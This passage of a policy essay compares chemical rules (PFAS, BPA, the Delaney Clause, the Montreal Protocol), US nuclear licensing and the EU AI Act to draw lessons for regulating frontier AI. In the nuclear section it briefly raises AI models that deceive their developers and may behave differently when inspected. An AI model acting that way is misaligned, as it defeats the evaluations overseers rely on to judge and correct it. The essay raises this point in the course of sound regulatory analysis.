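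In December 2024, the EU widened its approach by banning BPA from food packaging along with other bisphenols it had classed as hazardous. This makes it harder for companies to replace BPA with a related chemical known to be hazardous, but they can still use one that nobody has tested.

### Regulating thousands of relatives together

Substitution is a much bigger problem with PFAS, or "forever chemicals", which have very strong carbon-fluorine bonds and barely break down. DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon, and replaced it with others, known as GenX. In 2017 people in Wilmington, North Carolina, learned that GenX was in their drinking water.

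About 10,000 PFAS exist, and industry makes and uses more than 1,400 of them, according to *The EU approach to PFAS (“forever chemicals”)* (2026), a European Court of Auditors report. The auditors found that restricting one takes five years on average and that companies often replace it with another PFAS. Even if the EU ran 20 procedures at once, it would need 350 years to cover 1,400 substances.

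REACH was supposed to prevent this ignorance. But the European Court of Auditors found that EU law had not produced enough information to assess the hazards of most PFAS, so the principle of "no data, no market" remained largely theoretical for these chemicals. Assessments could take many years and still be inconclusive. Enforcement was also patchy, with a third of member states doing no specific checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025.

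In 2023 five countries formally proposed restricting all PFAS together. With a few exceptions, the proposal covers any substance that contains a certain kind of fully fluorinated carbon atom, whether or not anyone has shown that the substance is poisonous. The reason is that these chemicals, or what they break down into, persist for a very long time. If one turns out to be harmful, nobody can easily remove it from soil and water.

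This is a general precautionary rule within one family of chemicals, and, as expected, it is too broad. The family includes chemicals in raincoats and ski wax, which people could do without, but also materials in medical devices and computer chips, which may have no good substitute. The original proposal therefore gave some uses an extra five or twelve years after an 18-month transition. The public consultation drew more than 5,600 comments.

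ECHA's economic committee adopted its final opinion on restricting PFAS on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began in July 2021, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The committee supports a ban with specific exceptions, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026). Boursorama expects the legislation in early 2027 (*Polluants éternels*, 2026), but the Commission still has to write it and member states have to vote on it.

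This is slow, but restricting a single PFAS takes about five years. If the EU adopts the ban in 2028, it will have restricted thousands of chemicals in about seven years. The effect on other rules is a worse problem than the delay. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU had started no other new PFAS restrictions since the proposal, though some countries brought in their own. If a legislature wants both a general rule and specific ones, work on the general rule may delay the specific ones.

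Waiting also has costs. Weizman (2026), in *Forever chemicals to cost Europe half a trillion euros by 2050*, reports a Commission study that estimated PFAS pollution would cost at least €440 billion by the middle of the century. That minimum works out at less than €20 billion a year. Huppe (2026), in *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'*, estimates a much higher €52 billion to €84 billion a year for healthcare alone. One likely reason for the gap is that the Commission's study counted health costs for only a few regulated PFAS (The Brussels Times, *'Forever chemicals' pollution may cost EU €440b by 2050*). Neither figure shows how much of the damage a ban would prevent, because much of the pollution is already in the ground.

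### The reform that Europe dropped

In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH. It finished a first draft in September 2025, but its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of proposals, rejected it. On 27 April 2026 the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament that there would be no full revision. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reported that a plan to make companies register polymers, which are long-chain molecules such as plastics, appears to have been dropped. Teflon and some other PFAS are polymers, so dropping the plan leaves one of the data gaps open.

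Roswall justified the decision by saying that businesses and citizens need certainty and predictability, according to CDX's *No REACH Revision for Now* (2026). The National Law Review put more weight on pressure from political parties and member states, notably Germany. C&I's *EU REACH regulation* reported that the German chemical industry's association welcomed the decision as a milestone for Europe as an industrial location. Campaigners counted 93 meetings between the Commission and industry and only 14 with civil society, according to the Food Packaging Forum. These counts show that industry had more access to the Commission, but not that its arguments led to the decision.

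The Commission can still change REACH's technical annexes without a vote of the full Parliament, and could use this power to demand more data on low-tonnage substances. Other changes have loosened or narrowed the rules. In November 2026 ministers approved simpler labelling rules and confirmed that some stricter ones would be delayed from 2028 to 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026). The Commission has also replaced a broad entry on PVC plastic in its restriction programme with work on specific groups of substances, according to Szombathy's *Updated REACH Restrictions Roadmap brings Regulatory Clarity for PVC in Europe* (2026).

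This backlash has been limited. Industry and its allies stopped REACH from growing and delayed related rules, but the regulation itself has lasted almost twenty years. Companies that have already paid to register their products may not want repeal, because it would let in competitors that had not paid.

US policy has moved in a similar direction. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to judge the risk of each use of a chemical separately, rather than the chemical as a whole, and to take more account of workers' protective equipment. Two months later it proposed to exempt many companies, including importers of finished goods, from a duty to report on PFAS. In January 2026 Republicans on a House committee published a draft bill to amend TSCA, including its rules for new chemicals. Some states are moving in the opposite direction. Minnesota has banned intentionally added PFAS in 11 kinds of product,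 and from 2032 will extend the ban to all products unless the use of PFAS is unavoidable.

### A rule that allowed no risk

Congress tried a much stricter approach to food in 1958. The Delaney Clause prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose, and also applied to some pesticide residues in processed food. The regulator could not weigh the size of the risk against the benefit.

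The rule was easier to comply with in 1958, when chemists could usually detect residues only in parts per million. Within a few decades they could find some in parts per billion or even trillion. Far more food then contained a detectable carcinogen, though it had not become more dangerous. In 1987 a federal court ruled that a related clause on colourings allowed no exceptions, even for a dye that officials thought would cause cancer in at most one person in 19 billion.

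The clause could also make food less safe. Older pesticides stayed in use while the EPA slowly reviewed them, but the agency could reject a new one over a tiny cancer risk even if it was safer than the product it would replace. The National Academy of Sciences called this the "Delaney paradox" in 1987. It calculated that a standard allowing only negligible risks, applied to old and new pesticides alike, would remove about 98% of the estimated cancer risk from the pesticides it studied.

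In 1992 another court confirmed that the EPA could not ignore negligible risks from pesticides. Four years later Congress exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm. No one in the House voted against the change. Earlier, in 1977, the FDA had tried to ban the sweetener saccharin after tests on rats. There was a backlash from people who wanted diet drinks, and Congress suspended the ban within months.

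The Delaney Clause nevertheless covered pesticides for 38 years and still covers food additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval for the food dye Red No. 3, although the dye causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that does not occur in people. Like the EU's crop law, the clause may have lasted so long because few voters noticed what it banned.

### A list that governments could tighten

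The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that a list can work well if governments keep updating it. The treaty protects the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Its first version covered only eight substances: five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. It required countries to halve their use of the CFCs by the end of the century. These cuts would have been too small to stop ozone-destroying chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

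But the negotiators included a way to tighten the treaty. Scientific and technical panels review the evidence at least every four years. Member countries can then speed up the cuts for a listed substance, by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. The new schedule binds every member without further ratification. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By 1992 the members had added several more chemicals and brought the end of CFC production in rich countries forward to 1996. A UN-backed panel now expects the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

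The treaty had other advantages too. A few large companies made most of the CFCs and could sell replacements, a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside.

However, many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but can warm the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The treaty's list did not cover HFCs because its drafters were focused on ozone loss. Members did not agree to phase them down until the Kigali Amendment of 2016, more than twenty years after HFCs came into wide use. The gas that has replaced HFCs in many car air conditioners breaks down into a very persistent acid, and both the gas and the acid are classed as PFAS under the proposed European restriction.

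### Rules for models that don't exist yet

An AI law that lists dangerous capabilities could fail the way the limit on BPA did. Developers would test whether their models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but a later model might be dangerous for a reason that was not on the list. A compute threshold could also miss a more efficient successor, such as o1-mini.

Legislators could copy the Montreal Protocol's two speeds for changing rules. An agency could quickly tighten the requirements for a listed hazard, after a scientific review and within limits set by law, while adding a new kind of hazard would require a slower and more public decision. There would still be a delay before a new hazard was listed, such as the 27 months it took to list the Novichok nerve agents, so this system would work better alongside a general duty that covers unlisted hazards.

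Regulating AI models as a family is harder than regulating PFAS that way. A chemist can see from a molecule's structure that it belongs to the family and will probably persist, but there is no comparably simple way to identify a dangerous model. The nearest equivalent may be descent from a model already found to be dangerous. The law could presume that versions fine-tuned from that model, or trained on its outputs, are dangerous too until their developers show otherwise. This rule would not cover a dangerous model that another company had built independently.

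Experience with REACH and TSCA supports giving regulators the power to demand data before they can prove harm. An AI agency that had to show a model was risky before it could order tests would be in the same position as the EPA before 2016. But demanding data is useful only if the tests are informative. Toxicologists have standard methods and decades of experience, yet their results for PFAS are still often unclear. If tests for dangerous AI are much less informative, a "no data, no market" rule could either keep every frontier model off the market or allow them all on the basis of extensive but uninformative data.

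Better tests would create a different problem for a rule that allowed no risk. Testers would probably find that almost any capable model gives a would-be poisoner slight help, just as chemists eventually found traces of carcinogens in ordinary food. A capability threshold therefore has to specify how much help beyond that of a textbook or an older model is too much.

Officials also need to consider what people will use in place of a blocked model. If an agency blocks a model whose developer monitors it for misuse, some users will switch to a freely downloadable one that nobody monitors. The agency shouldn't have to study every conceivable substitute, which is roughly what the asbestos decision required of the EPA, but it should compare the model with the few substitutes that users are most likely to choose.

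## Nuclear power: what strict licensing prevented and what it cost

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has roughly the powers over reactors that Amodei wants an agency to have over frontier AI. It oversees one technology, employs specialists in it, and must give permission before anyone builds or runs a nuclear plant. It also has to plan for serious reactor accidents, which are rare but can empty whole towns for years.

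The record of nuclear licensing is hard to interpret because strict rules were only one reason US reactors were so expensive. Accidents, interest rates, weak demand for electricity and public fear also contributed, often in the same years.

### Permission and layers of protection

A company that wants to build a US reactor traditionally applies twice. It applies for a construction permit with a preliminary design and a suitable site, then for an operating licence with the final design and an emergency plan. This lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission review the plant again before it runs, but the company may spend billions of dollars before it knows whether it can switch the plant on. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for a single licence that covers both stages.

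The main design principle is *defence in depth*, meaning engineers assume any safeguard may fail and put another behind it. Ceramic pellets hold the radioactive material. The pellets sit in sealed metal tubes inside a thick steel vessel, which is itself inside an airtight containment building. Backup cooling systems should stop the fuel from melting, and local officials prepare evacuation plans in case everything else fails.

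In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped. Most studies have found no effect on the health of people living nearby. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 had no comparable building. Thirty people died within months, and the authorities eventually resettled about 350,000 people.

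This contrast is probably the best evidence that strict licensing prevented a disaster, since US rules required the containment building that held. But Chernobyl's reactor also had a design that let its power surge out of control, and a containment building might not have survived the explosion.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how often a plant's safeguards would all fail together. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safeguards would then have to fail, and multiply the probabilities.

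Suppose a plant loses its connection to the power grid once every 20 years. It then needs one of its two diesel generators to run the cooling pumps, and each generator fails to start one time in 50. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 2,500. If the operators then fail to restore power in time one time in ten, the yearly chance of this accident is 1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10, or 1 in 500,000. An assessor repeats the calculation for many other sequences of failures and adds up the results.

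The answer depends heavily on assuming that the failures are independent. If whatever cuts off the grid also disables both generators one time in 100, the chance rises 25-fold, to about 1 in 20,000. Something similar happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011. An earthquake cut the plant's grid connection, the tsunami that followed flooded most of its generators, and three reactors melted down.

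*Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) traces probabilistic risk assessment from the Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s, through Three Mile Island, to the NRC's formal policy of 1995. The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per *reactor-year* (one reactor running for one year). Reviewers thought the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident, two months later, mainly involved small leaks and human error, which the study had identified as important causes of meltdowns. The method had therefore helped to identify sources of danger, even though nobody could be confident in its estimate of the overall risk.

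### How safe is safe enough

A presidential commission on Three Mile Island prompted the NRC to state in 1986 how safe a reactor should be. The agency said that people near a plant should "bear no significant additional risk to life and health", and that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of generating electricity (Travers, 2000, *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*).

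The NRC quantified these goals. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes. Americans then had an annual risk of about 5 in 10,000 of dying in an accident and 2 in 1,000 of dying of cancer, so the limits were about 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per year.

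The benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years came later, in a memorandum of June 1990. It is a subsidiary objective, not a legal limit. When its staff proposed changes to the policy in 2000, the NRC told them to state that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. It also declined to make preventing severe core damage a safety goal. According to Travers, industry representatives thought that elevating the benchmark to a safety goal would create a much more conservative standard. Public Citizen, a consumer group, feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its rules, and doubted the risk calculations behind them.

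The safety goals are most useful for helping officials judge when further safeguards stop being worthwhile. Under its *backfit rule*, the NRC must order a change to an existing plant, whatever it costs, if the plant would otherwise lack "adequate protection". Other new requirements generally have to increase safety substantially and be worth their cost. But the NRC has never defined adequate protection as a number, so the most important threshold in the system is still a matter of judgement.

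If the world's roughly 400 reactors all just met the benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, there would be one such accident every 25 years. The actual record is somewhat worse. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, in which the benchmark rate would produce two accidents. There have been three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and they damaged five reactors in total.

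| What one counts | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many at the benchmark rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents worldwide | 1 in 6,700 | 32% |
| Five reactors worldwide | 1 in 4,000 | 5% |
| One accident in the United States, in about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 | 39% |

The 5% figure seems to count against the benchmark, but it is calculated as if the three Fukushima reactors failed independently, when one tsunami disabled them all. However, the table also leaves out partial melting at some older and experimental plants. The record therefore neither confirms nor refutes the benchmark. It also provides little evidence about how well the NRC does its job, because the agency had licensed only one of the five reactors.

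US power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before the meltdown at Three Mile Island and have run for about 4,500 since without another. One meltdown is too few to establish the earlier rate, but the pattern is what we would expect if companies and regulators had learned from the accident.

The newest estimates of reactor risk are too low to check by counting accidents. Japanese utilities put the chance of core damage at each of their operating reactors between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million a year. Even at the higher figure, 400 reactors would average one such accident every 250 years.

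### A duty without a number

For 50 years, the NRC has required plants, hospitals and universities to keep routine radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as *ALARA* (ABC News, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, 2026). It also sets fixed limits. The limit for the general public is 100 millirem a year, about ten times the dose from a chest X-ray.

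Under ALARA, a plant operator already far below the dose limit must still consider whether exposure could reasonably go lower, whereas an operator that meets a numerical safety goal has done enough. If a competitor finds a way to halve its workers' exposure, an inspector may expect the same from everyone. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, told the Associated Press that ALARA created a "moving target".

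The word "reasonably" does let a company consider costs, and regulators can make the duty more definite by putting a price on radiation. In 1975, the NRC adopted an interim value of $1,000 per person-rem for releases from power plants. A person-rem is a total dose of one rem (1,000 millirem), however many people share it. At that price, a filter that prevented 20 person-rem a year would be worth buying if it cost no more than $20,000 a year.

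The limits alone would give much weaker protection than the 1986 goals. Regulators commonly assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, by roughly 5 in 10,000 for each rem. On that assumption, someone who received the full 100 millirem would run an extra risk of 5 in 100,000 a year, 25 times the cancer goal for people near a plant. Actual doses are far lower, partly because of ALARA. Some scientists think the assumption exaggerates the danger of small doses. If they are right, part of the effort to reduce those doses has not made anyone safer.

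### Why reactors became so expensive

Critics of nuclear regulation have their strongest evidence in construction costs. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those built worldwide. They used *overnight costs*, which exclude interest. Costs rose rapidly in the US, but they rose much less in many other countries and fell for periods in some. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

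*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the Breakthrough Institute's summary of a study that two of its researchers co-wrote, highlights South Korea, where costs fell continuously. One Korean company designs, builds, owns and runs all the country's reactors. Korean reactors also need licences, so licensing alone does not make costs rise sharply.

In the United States, the timing of new rules seems to have done particular damage. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites Lovering and colleagues, who found that reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. After the accident, the NRC applied new safety requirements to half-finished plants, and builders had to redesign systems and redo work.

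In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) reject the optimistic conclusion. They say costs rose in almost every country from the 1970s onwards, and that the figures for the main exception, South Korea, are unaudited and come from the country's own nuclear utility. They also think small demonstration reactors from the 1950s reveal little about modern ones. They complained that the data were secret, though the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download.

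Their most important criticism is that overnight costs leave out interest. Suppose a company borrows $5 billion in equal yearly amounts to build a plant and pays 8% interest. If construction takes six years, the company owes about $6.4 billion when the plant is finished. If it takes twelve, the company owes about $8.2 billion, although the overnight cost is the same. A rule that delays construction can therefore cost far more than the extra steel and concrete it requires. Strikes and badly run building sites can also add interest by causing delays.

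Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down US construction costs in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*. For the four common reactor designs they examined, costs rose as companies built more plants of the same design. Indirect expenses, such as engineering services and site supervision, accounted for 72% of the increase for one standard type between 1976 and 1987.

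The direct costs of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of that increase came from safety measures that interfered directly with construction, such as inspections and quality checks. Another 30% or so came from research and redesign, and most of the rest came from a fall in productivity that safety rules did not directly cause. In one set of interviews, skilled workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules.

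The 30% is a share of the increase in one building's cost, although people sometimes quote it as regulation's share of the cost of nuclear power. If the building's cost had risen from $100 million to $200 million, direct safety interference would account for about $30 million of the rise. The building's direct costs made up 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987.

The figure could also understate the effect of regulation. The redesign was partly for safety. It gave the building a much thicker steel shell as part of a cooling system that depends less on operators in an emergency. Constant rule changes may also have hurt morale and productivity. Eash-Gates and colleagues had to judge what caused each change, and another team might have divided the increase differently.

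Some of the industry's trouble had little to do with the NRC. Koomey and colleagues note that US companies made 40% of their reactor cancellations before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity grew more slowly in the 1970s than the companies had expected, and high interest rates hurt any project that took a decade. On Long Island, a company spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, which never ran commercially. Local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan, and the state agreed to close the plant when the NRC was about to license it. A quicker licensing process might not have overcome this public rejection.

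No study separates all these causes well enough to determine regulation's share of the total. But the evidence suggests that changing the rules during construction cost much more than requiring the same safeguards from the start would have.

### Closing reactors that already worked

Two studies of decisions after Fukushima show what happens when a country stops using a technology because of a tail risk. They don't measure the effects of licensing, because the reactors had already been built.

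Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and closed the rest by 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how Germany would have generated its electricity without the phase-out. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They estimated that the phase-out cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by fossil-fuel air pollution. An earlier version of the study estimated about 1,100 such deaths a year.

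The benchmark for core damage allows a rough estimate of how much safety Germany gained from the phase-out. Ten reactors had closed by the end of 2017. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, closing them removed a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. To justify a cost of at least €3 billion a year, the average accident would have had to cost €3 trillion. Japan's government puts the cost of Fukushima at about 23 trillion yen, or less than €200 billion. For accidents that costly, the phase-out would have broken even only if each reactor's chance of core damage was at least fifteen times the benchmark.

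The main weakness of the German estimate is that it assumes wind and solar power would have grown just as much without the phase-out. If the phase-out made Germany build more of them, the lasting cost was lower. The total also depends on the value placed on a life, and doesn't fully count the benefit of producing less nuclear waste. Still, the gap is so wide that only very large corrections would reverse the result.

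In Japan, most reactors stopped for routine maintenance after the Fukushima accident, and officials did not let them restart. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi report in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) that imported fossil fuels replaced nuclear power and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. They compared death rates in 21 cities as prices and temperatures changed, and estimated that people used less heating and that at least 1,280 more died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. These cities had 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure would be about 4,600 if the effect was the same elsewhere.

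"Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle" concluded that shutting down Japan's reactors after the Fukushima accident killed more people, by raising electricity prices, than the accident itself did. Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima, but officials have linked more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the disaster's aftermath, many of them among old and sick people who had to move. The paper's estimate for the 21 cities it studied is lower than that, so its conclusion depends on applying the result to the whole country. The estimate may also attribute too many deaths to prices, because the government was urging people to save electricity at the same time. Some reactors would also have had to stay shut for safety work.

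Even with these doubts, both studies support Sunstein's warning that a precaution can create dangers of its own. The victims were hard to identify because a family whose grandmother died in a cold flat had no reason to connect her death with a decision about reactors.

### The rules now under revision

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to carry out what the NRC calls a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. Trump wants to quadruple US nuclear energy production to meet growing demand for electricity, partly from AI data centres.

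The NRC has since proposed many changes but finalized only a few. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported a 553-page licensing proposal in early July. A week later, *NRC Targets Faster Nuclear Licensing With NEPA Streamlining Proposal* (Patel, 2026) reported another on environmental reviews. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes a further proposal, which Newsroom America dates to 11 September.

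| Change | Announced or reported in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Separate licensing rules for very small reactors | May | Proposed |
| Overhaul of reactor licensing | July | Proposed |
| New rules for environmental reviews | July | Proposed |
| Replacing ALARA | July | Proposed |
| Fewer requirements in licensing and oversight | September | Proposed |
| Use of evidence from Energy and War Department reactors | October | Final |
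| Narrower reviews by the NRC's safety committee | November | Issued as final, but significant objections could stop it taking effect |

The ALARA proposal would keep the dose limits but replace the general duty with specified steps for companies, which would become stricter as workers' possible doses approached the limits. According to the Associated Press story on ABC News, the NRC expected in July to finish the rule in the coming months, and the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. In late August, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) still described the NRC as preparing to drop ALARA.

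The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity". He expects little change at existing plants but thinks clearer requirements would help companies design new, smaller reactors faster. Plants also have a financial reason to keep doses low, because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, warned that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in some cases, though not above the overall limit. He was particularly concerned about proposed changes to standards for radioactive emissions.

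The argument that the industry has its own incentive to limit radiation is more convincing for workers than for neighbours, since a plant doesn't pay more when people outside receive slightly higher doses. A better reform might have kept the duty to reduce doses and put an up-to-date price on each unit of radiation avoided, so that companies would know when they had done enough.

The October rule looks more modest. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) called it the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalised under the order. It lets a company support its application with tests and analyses from reactors that the Energy Department or the War Department has already authorised. The applicant must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain any differences in design, site or hazards. The NRC clarified this responsibility after receiving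 136 comments on its proposal.

Reusing good evidence saves money without reducing safety. But the executive order also says that the NRC should not revisit risks the departments have already addressed. The Energy Department promotes nuclear power as well as authorising its own test reactors. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s because it was both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and the NRC became the independent regulator. If the NRC accepted the department's conclusions as well as its data, it would lose some of that independence.

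The November rule concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, independent experts who advise the NRC. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee will concentrate on important safety questions, including those about "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments, so it was not yet in force in early December. This focus makes sense, but someone has to decide which problems are hard before the committee sees them, and reactors of a familiar type can still have serious accidents, as Three Mile Island's did.

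The basic requirement for a nuclear licence has survived since the 1950s, much longer than most rules, although it burdened a powerful industry. The present reversal began when a government decided it badly needed nuclear power. A narrow rule can therefore provoke a backlash too, and an agency can weaken much of its detail without Congress repealing the law.

### What an AI regulator could copy

An AI agency could adopt something like the backfit rule, with a higher bar for new requirements that force developers to redo finished work. Such a rule should be easier to apply to AI than to reactors, because training a model takes months and building a plant can take a decade. The agency could usually apply a new requirement to the next model, and interrupt work on the current one only when the danger was serious.

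It could also publish a safety goal, but the nuclear benchmark would be far too weak for AI. If ten developers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a century would be about 10%. The benchmark is tolerable for reactors because a damaged core often harms few people outside the plant, as at Three Mile Island. An AI goal would have to be much stricter, and nobody could yet calculate whether a model met it.

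Near misses need attention as well. In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and its core did not melt. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged his employer to warn other plants, but the operators at Three Mile Island had received no clear warning by the time of their accident. The state AI laws mostly require reports of incidents that have already hurt someone, so they might not cover a similar near miss in AI. Even a broader reporting duty would help only if somebody were responsible for reading the reports and warning other developers.

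Nuclear engineers also understood the physics of their reactors. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, at a rate engineers can calculate, so they can estimate how long operators have before the water boils away. Companies have also recorded for decades how often pumps and valves fail. There are no comparable failure rates for AI models that deceive their developers, and a model, unlike a pump, may behave differently when it is being inspected.

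The nuclear industry improved largely by studying its accidents. After Three Mile Island, US companies retrained their operators, redesigned control rooms and founded an institute to share what they learned. After Fukushima, the NRC required plants to keep portable pumps and generators protected from floods and earthquakes. The industry and its regulator could learn this way because the damage, though terrible in some cases, was limited, and investigators had a damaged plant to examine. An AI regulator that planned to learn the same way would be assuming that the first serious AI accident will also be limited.

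## AI laws so far: which were passed, delayed or withdrawn

No AI law has as long a record as reactor licensing. But legislators, governors and presidents have already postponed, replaced, vetoed or revoked several AI rules, and the broad ones seem at first sight to have done worst.

### Two kinds of rule in one European law

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines broad duties that depend on what people use AI for with a narrower chapter for general-purpose models. The European Commission's guide, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on a longer list of *high-risk* uses. Some other systems must meet transparency rules, and the rest, including spam filters, have almost no duties.

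High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, and running safety equipment in transport networks. Companies that sell AI for these purposes must manage its risks, keep records, test its accuracy and let people oversee it. Most of these uses carry little risk of catastrophe. A biased exam-marking system, for example, could harm thousands of students, but it couldn't kill a million people. The high-risk rules cover companies in many industries, but they fall far short of requiring all AI to be proven safe before release.

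The chapter on general-purpose models is closer to a frontier law. Developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The 10,000 chips that would take 116 days to reach the US states' threshold would reach this one in about 12 days.

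The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable, so the EU could cover a model like o1-mini, which the state laws don't cover. The EU rules would still be hard to apply to Quill, the small virology company. Quill started from a free model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so that model's original developer would have duties in the EU. But under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on those duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, and Quill used a fortieth.

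A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the act, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Northgate, the imaginary developer with $3 billion in revenue, could owe up to $90 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California.

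### Why Europe postponed the broader half

Most of the high-risk rules were due to start on that same day in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. It moved the start date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

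The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late. The standards turn a duty such as "accuracy" into something an engineer can test. According to the regulation's preamble, starting on time would have raised companies' costs too much.

The lack of national authorities explains the postponement better than the lack of standards does. Caroli pointed out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the standards are voluntary, so the law could have applied without them, but it could not work without national enforcers. Euronews (2025) quoted the head of an association of testing companies, who said many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. The testing companies stood to earn money from the rules, but the preamble also confirms that authorities were named late. Governments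 therefore helped cause a problem they later gave as a reason for postponement.

Competitiveness also mattered. The preamble cites it when explaining why companies need help with overlapping rules, and several changes go further than the delay in standards would justify. The original act required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. Now they must instead take measures to support that understanding. The amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved AI in machinery largely to the separate law on machines. Companies can generally keep selling a high-risk system without certification if they put the first unit on the market before the new deadline and don't significantly change the design. This gives them a reason to release products before December 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

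The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay fixed little. The standards are supposed to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, so a standard that suits one may be almost meaningless for another. Few organisations are qualified to assess a product under all the laws that apply to it. A start-up that doesn't know which procedure to follow may be just as unsure when the new deadline arrives.

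Raposo also criticises the 10²⁵ threshold, because only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether their models cross it. This objection is weaker, since those are the developers the threshold is meant for. A start-up with 100 of the same chips would need more than three years to reach it, so it can safely assume it hasn't.

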